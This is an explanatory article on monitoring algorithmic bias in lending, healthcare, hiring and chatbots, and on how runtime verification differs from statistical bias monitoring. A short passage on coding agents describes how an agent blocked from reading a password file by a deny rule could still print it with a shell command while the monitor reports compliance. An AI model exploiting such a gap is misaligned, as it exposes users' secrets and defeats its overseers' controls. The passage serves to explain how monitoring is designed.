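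If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. With a PPV of 90% and a true positive rate of 72% in both groups, the lender's false positive rates would be 27.6% for group A and 14.9% for group B. The lender could make all three measures equal across the groups only if the base rates were equal or its approvals were never wrong.

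Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a score used in US courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants received a high-risk rating nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Both findings were correct. Chouldechova analysed 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At those rates, equal predictive value and equal true positive rates would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual disparity was larger because the true positive rate was also higher for black defendants.

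So if an operator demanded a gap of zero on every measure, its alarm would never stop. But the theorem rules out only exact equality, and an operator can tolerate small gaps. If the lender's base rates were 75.5% and 73%, and both groups had a PPV of 90% and a true positive rate of 72%, the false positive rates would differ by only 3 points.

When base rates are far apart, the operator has to decide which mistake does the most harm. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing rule under which high-risk defendants receive the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among defendants who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between groups is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the range of penalties. If the gap is 20 percentage points and the range is 12 months, the group with the higher rate receives 2.4 extra months on average. That is a strong reason to monitor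 false positives in sentencing. For a lender, the comparable harm is refusing people who would repay, so equal opportunity seems the natural measure. The other measures are still worth recording, because a change in one group's base rate can shift its error rates even if the model remains as well calibrated as before.

### What the lender cannot see

Because of selective labels, the lender's log doesn't contain the full table above. The problem is worst for equal opportunity, the measure the lender most wants.

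The lender can't measure the gap in true positive rates using only the loans whose outcomes it knows. It approved every one of those loans, so the true positive rate comes out at 100% in both groups. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that the gap computed this way is always zero, whatever the true gap is, so a dashboard that used it would show perfect fairness every month.

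The log gives the approval rates and, eventually, the share of approved borrowers in each group who repay. It can also show whether scores above the cut-off are calibrated. For the true positive rate, it gives only a range. If all 900 rejected applicants from group B would have repaid, the rate is 990 / 1,890, or 52%, and if none would have, it is 100%. The range for group A is 59% to 100%. Because the ranges overlap, they don't show which group has the higher rate.

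To narrow the range, the lender has to make assumptions. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes reject inference, a set of methods popular in lending that include rejected applicants when building and testing a model. One version trains a model on approved borrowers and uses it to guess the missing outcomes. This assumes that the model is about as accurate for rejected applicants as for approved ones, in both groups.

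In the example, 310 of group B's 900 rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose the model's estimate for group A is exactly right, but its estimate for group B's rejected applicants is 10 percentage points too low, or 220 people. Group B's true positive rate then appears to be 82% instead of 76%. If the estimate is 10 points too high, or 400 people, the rate appears to be 71%, slightly below group A's. The lender could reach opposite conclusions from the same approvals, depending on an error it cannot check directly.

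Trying out a range of errors like this is a simple form of sensitivity analysis. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) applies the technique to fairness measures and argues that a bank with the same missing outcomes should at least measure fairness for the population on which it uses the model. Valdrighi and colleagues give a formal guarantee for some measures, such as the difference in accuracy between groups. The true gap is certain to stay within a tolerance if the estimated gap and the distortion from guessing are each no more than half that tolerance. The conditions for equal opportunity are stricter.

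In a second approach, the lender gives more weight to approved borrowers who resemble rejected applicants, and uses their repayments to estimate how the rejected applicants would have behaved. This works only if the recorded information captures the differences between approved and rejected applicants, and if the lender has approved some applicants of every kind. A lender with a fixed cut-off score doesn't meet the second condition, because it has approved nobody below the cut-off. Valdrighi and colleagues reduce this problem by pooling the people accepted under all earlier policies. The lender in the example could use loans it made before it raised its cut-off, if applicants with those scores still repay as often as they did then.

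The most direct approach is to approve a few rejected applicants at random. The cost described earlier still applies, and the smaller group provides very few cases. Approving 1% of rejected applicants would now provide about 30 cases a month from group A and nine from group B. Valdrighi and colleagues built an algorithm that combines guessing, reweighting and exploration, and it was about as fair as a version with access to every outcome. They tested it in partly simulated environments, so its performance with a real lender's applicants is unknown.

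### When the outcome label is biased

A monitor can have every outcome label and still miss a serious bias if the labels measure the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this problem in software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The software did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, on the assumption that expensive patients had the greatest need.

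Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. The health system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment in the extra-care programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The hospital system had been spending about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of conditions. A score that predicted costs accurately therefore understated Black patients' need.

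An ordinary bias monitor would have shown no problem. The score was well calibrated on cost, the label it used. Among the riskiest 5% of patients, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Selection rates would have been even more reassuring. Black patients accounted for 11.9% of the annual records but 17.7% of those above the threshold, so the software flagged them at about 1.6 times the rate of White patients. But Black patients were sicker on average and should have made up a still larger share.

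The researchers found the bias by comparing the score with a measure of health that the software had not been trained to predict. They then trained new models on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse at identifying high-cost patients. The patients it selected accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those selected by the cost model.

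The study's best-known figure is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate comes from a simulation that swapped healthier White patients for sicker Black patients until those at the threshold were equally ill. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, wrongly attribute the increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. The retrained models give a better idea of what a new label alone would achieve. Ragnedda and Ruiu are still right that an audit accepting the system's objective can approve a model that is "competently predicting the wrong thing".

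Human review corrected little of this. Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%.

A hospital could guard against this problem by regularly comparing scores with a measure closer to need, such as blood pressure or the number of active conditions. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* proposes a method for comparing possible labels and reports that, in this case, the method could identify the least biased one using records from only 1,024 patients. Someone still has to think of a better label and collect the data for it before the method can compare it with others.

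Repayment is a more direct label for a lender than cost is for a hospital, but it isn't neutral either. Kusner and Loftus (2020), reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, give the example of a disabled person who finds it harder to repay a loan because employers discriminate. Equal opportunity compares only people who repay, so it leaves out the effect of that discrimination.

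### When pooling hides the gap

Averages can also mislead when an operator splits the data by group but combines different kinds of decisions. Suppose a screening tool recommends 560 of 800 Black applicants for warehouse jobs (70%) and 480 of 800 white applicants (60%). For finance jobs, it recommends 60 of 200 Black applicants (30%) and 120 of 200 white applicants (60%). Overall, it recommends 62% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, which looks fair even though it recommends Black applicants for finance jobs at half the rate of white applicants.

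*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of masking in data from pymetrics, which screens job applicants by how they play online games. The data covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all positions, the tools recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio to the white rate was 0.90, well above four-fifths, and an earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers had also found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

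Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. These positions received 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the tools had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most favoured group in each position, they would have recommended about 41,000 more applications from these two groups.

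Grouping positions by occupation also hid most of the problem. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the limit, but one in six positions showed adverse impact. The researchers conclude that regulators and auditors should measure each position separately. This recommendation has consequences for New York's audit law.

The finding is especially useful because pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before release. Stanford University (2026) reported in June that the researchers did not yet know why gaps remained. The applicants for a particular job may have differed from the people on whom pymetrics had tested the model.

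About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, and the analysis covered only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported theirs. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their totals too low. They also had no measure of how good the applicants were, so they could compare selection rates but not equal opportunity, and they could not say whether any employer broke the law. The paper has no record of how human recruiters would have treated the same applicants, so it does not support the claim in the researchers' own summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), that the tools "increase racial bias". Its evidence also comes from one vendor's games, and tools that use language models to read résumés may behave differently.

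The study found another harm that comparisons between groups don't measure. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none, a higher rate than would be expected if the four decisions were independent. No single employer could have discovered this from its own records, but the vendor could because it screened the same people for many employers.

### Measuring bias in chatbots

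When a company uses a language model to screen applicants, it can count recommendations by group in the same way. Most chatbot conversations, such as requests for a story or help with a spreadsheet, involve no such decision, so there is no approval rate to compare. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* does not prescribe a fixed standard such as the four-fifths ratio for general-purpose models, because what counts as fair depends on how people use them. It recommends that deployers carry out the evaluations because they are closer to the users.

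One way to measure bias in open-ended replies is to change only the user's name, or a stated identity, and see whether the reply changes. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) did this with names at OpenAI in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. Because ChatGPT can store a user's name, they took the first messages of real conversations and generated new replies as if users with different names had sent them. They chose names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, and tested six models. They then used a language model to compare the replies and judge whether the differences reinforced a harmful stereotype.

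In one case, a user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Giving the teaching answer to a woman and the engineering answer to a man could count as a harmful stereotype. But ChatGPT can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one pair of replies isn't enough to show bias. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of expected ones. If 12 pairs in 100 fitted the stereotype and nine reversed it, the net rate would be 3%. Small changes in wording could also affect the results. When the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the ECE prompt, the difference between replies to female and male names disappeared.

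Across random English prompts, the rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. As with the hiring data, this average hid variation between tasks. When asked to write a story, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, had a rate above 2%, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant difference in the quality of replies between groups. The grader's ratings matched human ratings closely on gender but less closely on race, so the results on race are less certain.

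Changing only the name makes the cause of any difference clear, but the test misses biases related to what people ask about and how they write. Speech recognition, for example, makes more errors with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and changing the speaker's name would not reveal this. The name test works best combined with grading real conversations and comparing the results by group. Grading would capture differences in language, but a gap in quality might arise because one group asks harder questions.

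AI companies still test for bias in 2026, though the published tests are narrow. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's safety tests, lists a first-person fairness evaluation as its only bias test and gives it less than a page. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 covers political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a set of questions designed to reveal reliance on social stereotypes. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 performed similarly to its earlier models on bias and integrity. Companies publish system cards when they release a model, so the cards are a starting point for monitoring. Eloundou and colleagues meant their method for ongoing use, and an operator could repeat it on each month's conversations, using the same names and grader.

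## How does runtime verification differ from bias monitoring?

A bias monitor compares rates across many cases. Runtime verification checks whether a running system has followed an exact rule, such as "no refusal letter goes out before a human review". The two are easy to confuse because both read the log of a deployed system and raise alarms.

### Traces, specifications and verdicts

A trace is the recorded sequence of events that a running system produces. A specification is an exact statement, usually in a formal language, of what a trace must satisfy. The monitor is a program that reads the trace one event at a time and gives one of three verdicts after each event:

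- **True:** the trace satisfies the specification, whatever happens next.
- **False:** the trace violates the specification, and nothing that happens later can repair it.
- **Not yet known:** later events could still decide the matter.

Engineers can also try to prove before release that a program will never break a rule. A proof covers every possible run, but it requires a model of how the program works, and learned systems are often too complex to model. Runtime verification checks only the run that takes place, so it can treat the system as a black box.

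Suppose the lender's policy is that a refused applicant gets no letter until a loan officer has reviewed the refusal. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, expresses the rule like this:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{refuse} \rightarrow (\neg\,\text{letter}\;\,\mathbf{W}\;\,\text{review})\big)$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every point in the trace", the arrow means "if … then", and $\neg$ means "not". $\mathbf{W}$ ("weak until") means that the statement on its left must hold until the event on its right happens, or forever if that event never happens. So whenever the lender refuses an application, no letter may follow until there has been a review.

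The monitor applies the rule to each application separately. Here is one morning's trace for applications 17 and 18.

| Time | Event | Verdict for 17 | Verdict for 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Model refuses 17 | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| 9:02 | Model refuses 18 | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| 9:40 | Officer reviews 17 | Not yet known | Not yet known |
| 10:00 | Lender sends letter to 17 | Not yet known | Not yet known |
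| 10:01 | Lender sends letter to 18 | Not yet known | **False** |

Application 18's verdict stays false even if an officer reviews it at noon. Application 17 has followed the rule so far, but the lender could still reopen it, refuse it again and send a second letter without a review. The rule "an officer reviews this application at some point" can come out true, and the review at 9:40 makes it permanently true.

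This monitor needs very few computing resources. For each application, it has to store only whether a refusal is waiting for review and whether the lender has already broken the rule.

### Rules that need a deadline

Now suppose the lender promises that every refused applicant eventually gets reasons. With $\mathbf{F}$ for "now or at some later point", the rule is:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{refuse} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{reasons})$$

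If the log shows a refusal and no reasons for the next two years, the lender still hasn't broken this rule, because it could still give them later. Every real trace is finite, and no finite trace can refute the rule. The monitor would output "not yet known" for as long as it ran.

A deadline fixes this:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(\text{refuse} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{\le 30\text{ days}}\,\text{reasons})$$

If the lender refuses someone on 1 March and has given no reasons by the end of 31 March, the verdict becomes false. The violation is the absence of an event, so no new log entry triggers the check, and the monitor needs a clock as well as the log.

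The word "fairness" has an older meaning in verification that can mislead readers. Verification researchers may call a coin fair if an endless series of tosses keeps producing both heads and tails, even if 99% are heads. For bias monitoring, the coin is fair only if about half the tosses are heads. A finite series of tosses is enough to estimate the share of heads, but it can't show whether both sides would keep coming up forever.

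### Blocking an AI agent's action

A monitor that checks an action before it takes effect can prevent a violation. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) write in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* that a runtime monitor's output usually goes to a supervisory layer, which can respond with a fail-safe action. The lender could connect its monitor to the mailing system and hold back the letter to applicant 18.

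AI coding agents already work under simple rules of this kind. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a user can write a "deny" rule that forbids the agent from reading a file containing passwords. The software checks each file-reading request against the rule and blocks any match before the tool runs, whatever reason the model gives. OpenAI, by contrast, reviews its internal coding agents' sessions after they end, when the harm may already have occurred.

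A rule protects only against the actions it covers. If a rule meant to protect a user's password file restricts the file-reading tool but not shell commands, the agent may still be able to print the file with a command. The monitor would then correctly report that the agent had followed the rule, even though it had exposed the user's passwords.

### How the lender can follow every rule and still favour one group

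| | Runtime verification | Bias monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a problem | A single event, such as one early letter | A pattern across hundreds or thousands of decisions |
| Data required | The event log | The log, each person's group and often the outcome labels |
| Result | A definite verdict | An estimate with a margin of error |
| Response | Can block the action at once | Usually an investigation, then a change of model or policy |
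| Main source of dispute | Whether the rule covers what its author meant | Which measure of bias to use |

In the month described earlier, the lender approved 62% of group A and 55% of group B, and refused 3,940 people. Suppose officers reviewed every refusal before any letter went out, every refused applicant received reasons within 30 days, every decision matched the cut-off, and the model never used anyone's group as an input. The runtime monitor would find no violation in the 10,000 applications, even though the approval rates differed by 7 percentage points, because each of these rules applies to a single application and an approval rate is calculated across many. It would also find no violation if the lender had refused everyone in group B, as long as every decision still followed these rules.

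The reverse can also happen. A lender could approve both groups at exactly the same rate and send every refusal letter too early.

A rule can compare applicants. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes a check on the last ten steps of a lending trace. It gives a signal if even one pair of applicants from different groups had the same credit score but received different decisions. But the two applicants may have had different incomes or asked for different amounts, so the signal identifies a decision to examine and doesn't establish bias.

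Bias monitoring can sometimes return a verdict rather than an estimate. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, distinguish the results a system has already produced from the probabilities that produced them. The lender can find the 7-point gap in last month's approvals by counting. If it adopted the rule "no month's gap may exceed 8 points", a monitor with a few counters could return a definite verdict at the end of each month. The lender needs an estimate to judge whether its system tends to favour group A or whether the gap arose by chance in a few hundred applications.

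Predicting the long-run gap requires a further assumption, usually that the system's probabilities stay fixed or change in a known way. Cano and colleagues give the example of a process that produces only tails up to some unknown step and only heads afterwards. While the tails continue, no monitor can determine whether the switch will ever come. Checking that something "eventually" happens poses the same difficulty, but setting a deadline removes it.

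### Estimating the gap with a guarantee

Classical runtime monitors have a fixed number of internal states. That is enough to record that a refusal is awaiting review, but not to track an approval rate over an unlimited number of applications, which requires counting. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations*, by Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik (2023), credits *Fairness-Aware Programming*, by Albarghouthi and Vinitsky (2019), with pioneering the work that joined the two fields.

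Albarghouthi and Vinitsky's method lets programmers attach a fairness requirement to the code that makes a decision. As the program runs, a monitor estimates each probability in the requirement, puts an interval around it, and combines the intervals. The method assumes that cases are drawn independently from a population that doesn't change.

The lender can do the calculation by hand with Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose $n$ applicants in a group each have the same unknown probability of approval, independently of one another. With probability at least $1-d$, the observed approval rate then lies within this distance of the true probability:

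$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/d)}{2n}}$$

The lender sets $d = 0.025$ for each group, so the chance that either interval misses is at most 5%. Suppose the approval rates in the first quarter of the month, roughly a week, were the same as in the whole month.

| Cases so far | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week: 2,000 and 500 | 62% ± 3.3 | 55% ± 6.6 | 7 ± 9.9 points |
| One month: 8,000 and 2,000 | 62% ± 1.7 | 55% ± 3.3 | 7 ± 5.0 points |

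After a week, the data are compatible with anything from a 2.9-point advantage for group B to a 16.9-point advantage for group A. After a month, with four times as many cases, the interval is half as wide and runs from a 2-point to a 12-point advantage for group A. Two-thirds of the remaining uncertainty comes from group B, so extra applications from group A would narrow the interval much less than extra ones from group B.

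This guarantee holds at one moment, which the lender must choose in advance. A lender that recalculates after every application needs a stronger guarantee. If $I_t$ is the interval after $t$ cases, the two are:

$$\text{One moment:}\quad \text{for every } t,\;\; P(\text{true gap} \in I_t) \ge 95\%$$

$$\text{All times:}\quad P(\text{for every } t,\ \text{true gap} \in I_t) \ge 95\%$$

A monitor with only the one-moment guarantee will almost certainly be wrong at some point if it runs long enough, as Cano and colleagues point out.

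Albarghouthi and Vinitsky obtained an all-times guarantee by dividing the permitted 5% among all future checks. For example, the first check could use 61% of it, the second 15% and the third 7%, with shares that shrink fast enough never to exceed the total. But later checks have so little left that their intervals become very wide. Newer methods save much of this cost by treating checks in blocks, each longer than the last. Cano and colleagues give this distance for a single rate:

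$$\sqrt{\frac{1.1\,\big(2\ln(\pi \ln n/\sqrt{6}) + \ln(2/d)\big)}{n}}$$

For the lender's month, the margin of error is 3.6 points for group A and 7.0 for group B. The gap is therefore 7 ± 10.6 points, a range that includes zero. If the rates stayed the same, the interval would first exclude zero early in the third month. Allowing the lender to check the results at any time about doubles the width of its interval after one month.

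### Monitors based on Markov chains

Thomas Henzinger's group at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria extended this approach to a wider range of systems. Its monitors model the system and the people it deals with as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. In the lending example, the process draws an applicant from a certain group with a certain credit score, moves to "approved" or "refused", then starts again. The monitor doesn't have to be given any of the probabilities, but it relies on them never changing.

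This is a severe assumption for continuous monitoring, because it rules out retraining and any shift in the mix of applicants that alters the approval rates. The lender in the example recently raised its cut-off, so a monitor that had run through the change would combine results from the old policy and the new one. The obvious precaution is to restart the monitor with each new version or cut-off, but this discards the cases it has already counted.

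The user writes the fairness measure as arithmetic on the chain's probabilities. Demographic parity is one group's probability of approval minus the other's, and the four-fifths ratio is one divided by the other. The language also covers measures from outside lending. In one example, a college sets an entrance cut-off, students can pay for private lessons to reach it, and the measure is the average amount that well-qualified students have to spend.

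To estimate the difference in approval rates between groups A and B, the monitor matches the first applicant from A with the first from B, counts an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and subtracts. It repeats this for each later pair. The average of these differences estimates the gap, and the monitor puts a single interval around it.

Unmatched decisions from the larger group could pile up without limit. But if decisions within a group are independent and all have the same probability of being approvals, their order carries no information. The monitor therefore stores only the count of each outcome and draws from these counts in random order when it needs to match a decision from the other group.

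Henzinger and colleagues report that their 2025 method is always at least as accurate as combining separate intervals. They demonstrate this with a sum of several probabilities that start from the same state, where each visit provides information about every term. But the lender has four times as many applicants in group A as in group B, so after a month there are only 2,000 pairs, and 6,000 applications from group A are left unpaired. The 2025 formula then gives an interval of ±6.1 points, compared with ±5.0 from separate intervals. If each group had 5,000 applicants, pairing would give ±3.8 and separate intervals ±4.2. So the 2025 method is better for balanced groups and long expressions, but a lender with a small minority group may do better with separate intervals.

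Equal opportunity is harder, because the lender never learns whether refused applicants would have repaid. Bayes' rule gives the true positive rate in terms of three other quantities:

$$P(\text{approve} \mid \text{would repay}) = \frac{P(\text{repay} \mid \text{approve}) \times P(\text{approve})}{P(\text{would repay})}$$

The lender can estimate the two quantities in the numerator for each group. The denominator depends on the group's base rate, which the lender has to supply as a known constant. If the lender set group B's base rate too high, group B could appear worse off than group A when it is better off, as with the guessed outcomes described earlier. The interval around the estimate would not reflect this error, because the formal guarantee assumes that the constant is correct.

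In the group's experiments with simulated bank and college data, the monitors updated in less than a millisecond after each observation, so speed is not an obstacle. The versions that the group published in 2023 had a guarantee that held for only one moment, and the 2025 paper adds versions whose guarantee holds at all times.

### When an outsider sees only part of the system

A regulator or other third party may see each applicant's group and the lender's decision but not the credit score. Because the score is hidden, their observations may not behave like a simple Markov chain, which creates a statistical problem.

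Suppose a machine has two coins. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the machine tosses the same coin for a very long time before it switches. In the long run, half the tosses are heads. But during a long stretch of mostly heads, a monitor that treated the tosses as independent would report a bias with high confidence. A lender could produce the same effect if strict and lenient officers took turns for months at a time.

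Henzinger and colleagues therefore require that the process has settled into its long-run pattern before the monitor starts, and that it doesn't cycle through its states at fixed intervals. The user must also supply an upper limit on the "mixing time", which is how long it takes for the effect of the starting point to fade. A larger limit produces a wider interval. The 2023 guarantee holds at a single moment, and here too the 2025 paper adds a version that holds at all times simultaneously.

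An outsider could rarely supply a good limit on the mixing time, and a cautious limit makes the interval too wide to be useful. The 2025 paper tested the method on a simulated lender with 171 hidden states and a mixing-time limit of about 170,590 steps. Each update for demographic parity took 47 millionths of a second on average. After about 700 million steps, the estimate had nearly settled, but the interval still covered every possible value. Narrowing it to ±10 points would take about a trillion observations. Even if each application supplied three observations, a lender with 10,000 applications a month would need more than two million years.

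In 2023, Henzinger and colleagues described the intervals as "reasonably tight". The lending experiment does not support that description, although a sharper limit on the mixing time and a direct estimate of the approval rates would tighten the intervals. For now, an outsider would learn more by obtaining each group's counts and applying the simple formula above, as long as successive decisions are close to independent.

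### When decisions change the population

*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* drops the assumption that the population stays fixed. Its lending monitor estimates the difference between two groups' average credit scores while the bank's decisions change those scores. In a group of 10,000 people, for instance, one repayment might raise a borrower's score by a point and the group's average by one ten-thousandth of a point.

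The monitor keeps a running total of such changes. Suppose they have raised the group's average by 2 points since monitoring began, and the next applicant has a score of 612. The monitor counts this score as 610 when it estimates the starting average, then adds 2 points to that estimate to get the current average. This lets it combine old and new observations even though the average has moved.

The bank can change its policy at any time without invalidating the result, but the guarantee holds only at one moment. The user also has to supply a "change function", the rule for how much each event alters the group's average, and an error in it would accumulate with every loan. This function would be hard to get right because a real credit score depends on many things besides one lender's loans.

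### Stream-based monitoring with RTLola and FairMon

Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany use RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data. An RTLola program computes new streams from incoming streams of events and raises an alert when a "trigger" condition becomes true. Engineers had already used such languages to monitor unmanned aircraft and computer networks. In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) used RTLola to monitor bias.

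RTLola can link a decision to an outcome that comes much later. It groups all events with the same identity number into one case. For COMPAS, the score used in US courts, it waits two years after each defendant's assessment and then records whether the person reoffended. RTLola can also check the deadline rule described above, so the lender could monitor its letters and its approval rates with one tool.

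Early results are volatile. If the first woman to apply for a job is rejected, the acceptance rate for women is 0%. To prevent a false alarm, Baumeister and colleagues combine the data with an initial guess:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\text{accepted} + \text{guess} \times k}{\text{applicants} + k}$$

The guess counts as $k$ imaginary applicants. With a guess of 50% and $k = 24$, the estimated acceptance rate after one rejection is 12/25, or 48%.

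They used these settings in a simulated hiring system that accepted 50% of men and 20% of women, with an alarm limit of 10 points. The monitor raised alarms continuously from about time point 85. It raised no alarms when the system accepted 50% of each group.

The settings matter a great deal. In a simulation of university seminar places, with $k = 80$ and a limit of 10 points, random selection produced 187 times as many alarms as a procedure designed to equalise acceptance rates. With $k = 30$, it produced only about six times as many. Smoothing can also hide a real problem in a small group. If $k$ is 100 and a lender has approved 4 of 20 applicants from a minority, the monitor shows an approval rate of 45% instead of the actual 20%.

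Baumeister and colleagues compare these smoothed estimates directly with the limit and attach no interval, so their method gives no guarantee about the error rate of its alarms, at one moment or over time. Its strengths are flexibility and speed. In the seminar simulation, it was faster than both an ordinary database and a specialised streaming database. The ordinary database took more than 100 seconds to process 500 applicants for a measure that compared acceptance rates within each seminar.

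The researchers also replayed the COMPAS data from Broward County as if it were arriving live. Once the first two-year outcomes were available, the gap in false positive rates passed the 10-point limit within a month. They conclude that monitoring can detect unfairness early, and argue that the initial two-year wait matters little because courts use such tools for a long time. But the data covered assessments from 2013 and 2014, so the courts would have scored nearly every defendant in the dataset before the alarm.

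Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, make the method easier to use. FairMon adds probabilities to RTLola as a built-in operation, so the lender could monitor demographic parity with one line:

`trigger abs(approved.prob(given: group_a) - approved.prob(given: group_b)) > 0.1`

Part of the COMPAS specification shrank from 30 lines to 13. FairMon also draws live charts, with a red bar wherever a trigger fires. The initial guess is now optional, but the result still has no interval around it.

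FairMon can read both a company's internal logs and data the company has published. Large online platforms in the European Union report their content moderation decisions to a public database. Baumeister and colleagues used FairMon to examine Google Play's decisions from December 2025 by language. Software made more than 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month. For German content, the share varied widely and often fell below 80%, but came close to 100% at weekends.

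They suggest that a shortage of moderators who speak certain languages may explain the differences, and the weekend pattern fits a staffing explanation. But the figures show only how Google Play made its decisions, not whether they were right, which would matter more to a user whose app was removed. Comparing error rates by language would require checking a sample of decisions, or at least having data on successful appeals.

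### Fairness shields

The tools described so far can raise an alarm about bias but do not change the decisions. A fairness shield changes individual decisions to keep a measure of bias within a limit, so it can intervene as a rule-based monitor can with a letter or an agent's command.

Suppose the lender will decide on ten applicants from each group, and the approval rates must end up no more than 10 percentage points apart. It has approved six of the ten applicants from group A and four of the first nine from group B. The model now refuses group B's tenth applicant. This would leave the rates at 60% and 40%, so the shield approves the loan instead, which brings group B's rate to 50%.

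A shield could do this by waiting until the end and correcting whatever was wrong, but that might have a high cost or come too late. Cano and colleagues describe a shield that calculates in advance, for each possible sequence of decisions, the lowest expected cost of finishing within the limit. It assigns an infinite cost to any sequence after which finishing within the limit is impossible. As each decision arrives, the shield overturns it if doing so leads to a lower expected cost.

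The guarantee applies at the end of the window, and the rates may be far apart before then. For a single rate in one window of fixed length, the shield can guarantee success. When windows repeat and the shield compares groups, it can guarantee only that the rates will probably be within the limit at the end of each window.

The main objection is that an individual's result depends on how many other people the lender has already approved. In the example, if the lender had approved five of group B's first nine applicants, the refusal of the tenth would have stood, even with the same income, debts and credit score. The lender would struggle to explain the refusal to her, because it would have been decided by another applicant's approval.

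Decisions can depend on other people even without a shield. When a university seminar has 20 places, whether a student gets in depends on who else applies. But a lender has no fixed number of places, and borrowers reasonably expect a decision based on their own circumstances. Cano and colleagues mention gentler interventions, such as overturning decisions only with a small probability or setting a separate cut-off score for each group. Separate cut-offs would at least treat applicants from the same group with the same score alike, though they would deliberately treat applicants from different groups differently.

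Shields also require more knowledge than monitors. To calculate the least disruptive intervention, the designer needs to know how likely each kind of applicant and decision is. The lender uses a monitor because it doesn't know these probabilities, or can't be sure they have stayed the same. Cano and colleagues suggest future research on combining monitoring and shielding for systems whose behaviour is unknown.

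## When is a gap between groups certain enough to act on?

A lender that finds a 7-point gap in approval rates could retrain its model, change its cut-offs, reread the refused applications or wait for another month's figures. Retraining costs money and alters decisions for thousands of people, so the lender needs to know whether the gap would persist if it did nothing. How certain it can be depends mostly on the size of the smaller group, but also on how many gaps it checks and how often.

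### Small groups

Suppose the lender approves 60% of a large group with 8,000 applicants a month, and about 55% of a smaller group. The table shows what the lender could learn about smaller groups of various sizes from a single test at the 5% level. The table uses the normal approximation, which gives narrower intervals than the Hoeffding bound used earlier.

| Smaller group's applicants per month | Margin of error on its approval rate | Gap the test would detect in four months out of five | Time needed to detect a 5-point gap |
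|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | ±2.2 points | 3.5 points | 2 weeks |
| 250 | ±6.2 points | 8.9 points | 3 months |
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 14 points | 8 months |
| 25 | ±19.5 points | 28 points | 2½ years |

The last column comes from a standard formula for the number of people needed from the smaller group:

$$n_B = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}\left[p_B(1-p_B) + \frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{r}\right]$$

Here $d$ is the gap to detect, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the approval rates, and $r$ is the number of group A applicants for each one from group B. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. When $r = 4$, the lender needs about 970 applicants from group B and 3,900 from group A. When the groups are the same size, it needs about 1,530 from each.

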